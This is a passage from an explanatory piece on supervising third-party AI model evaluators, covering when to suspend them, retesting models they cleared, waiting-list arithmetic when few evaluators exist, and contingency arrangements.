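Some faults justify immediate suspension, such as invented results or an open internet connection during a live hacking test. With an open connection, outsiders may get hurt while the evaluator is still looking for the cause.

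The supervisor also has to decide what to do about models the evaluator has already cleared, because every result since the last successful check is in doubt. If an evaluator does eight assessments a year, yearly checks could leave eight models in doubt but quarterly checks only about two, which is a good argument for small, frequent checks. The supervisor can start with models that are still in use and that passed narrowly. A different evaluator should retest them with its own harness. If the only fault was that nobody had read the transcripts properly, a second team could read the saved transcripts without needing the model.

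### When there is nobody else to hire

Suspending one of very few evaluators delays testing for every developer it serves. In the earlier example, four teams shared a waiting list. With demand of 24 assessments a year, each team was busy 70% of the time and the average wait was two weeks. If the supervisor suspended one team and the other three took over its work, the average wait would climb towards 26 weeks if the suspension lasted long enough. If demand were 31 assessments a year, the three remaining teams could complete only 26 a year, and the waiting list would grow until the suspension ended.

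The supervisor can make suspension more practical by preparing for it. Before any suspension, each developer could name a second evaluator and settle the confidentiality agreements and security checks. The supervisor could hold copies of the test packages so that a new team doesn't have to build everything from scratch.

The supervisor can also let a suspended evaluator work under another organisation's control. That organisation's staff could approve the test environment and sign the report while the suspended team runs the tasks. Or the supervisor could let the evaluator resume under new conditions, as Anthropic did with outside hacking tests after the break-ins, but these conditions would apply to the evaluator's work for all its clients at once.

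Sometimes only one team will be qualified to test for a danger, such as whether a model could help someone make a particular kind of pathogen. If that team's work gets worse, the supervisor has to compare weak testing with none. The team is still worth keeping if it misses a fifth of dangerous abilities but discloses that weakness in its reports. If it leaves its test machines open to the internet, however, it has to stop testing until it has cut off that access, even if every release has to wait.
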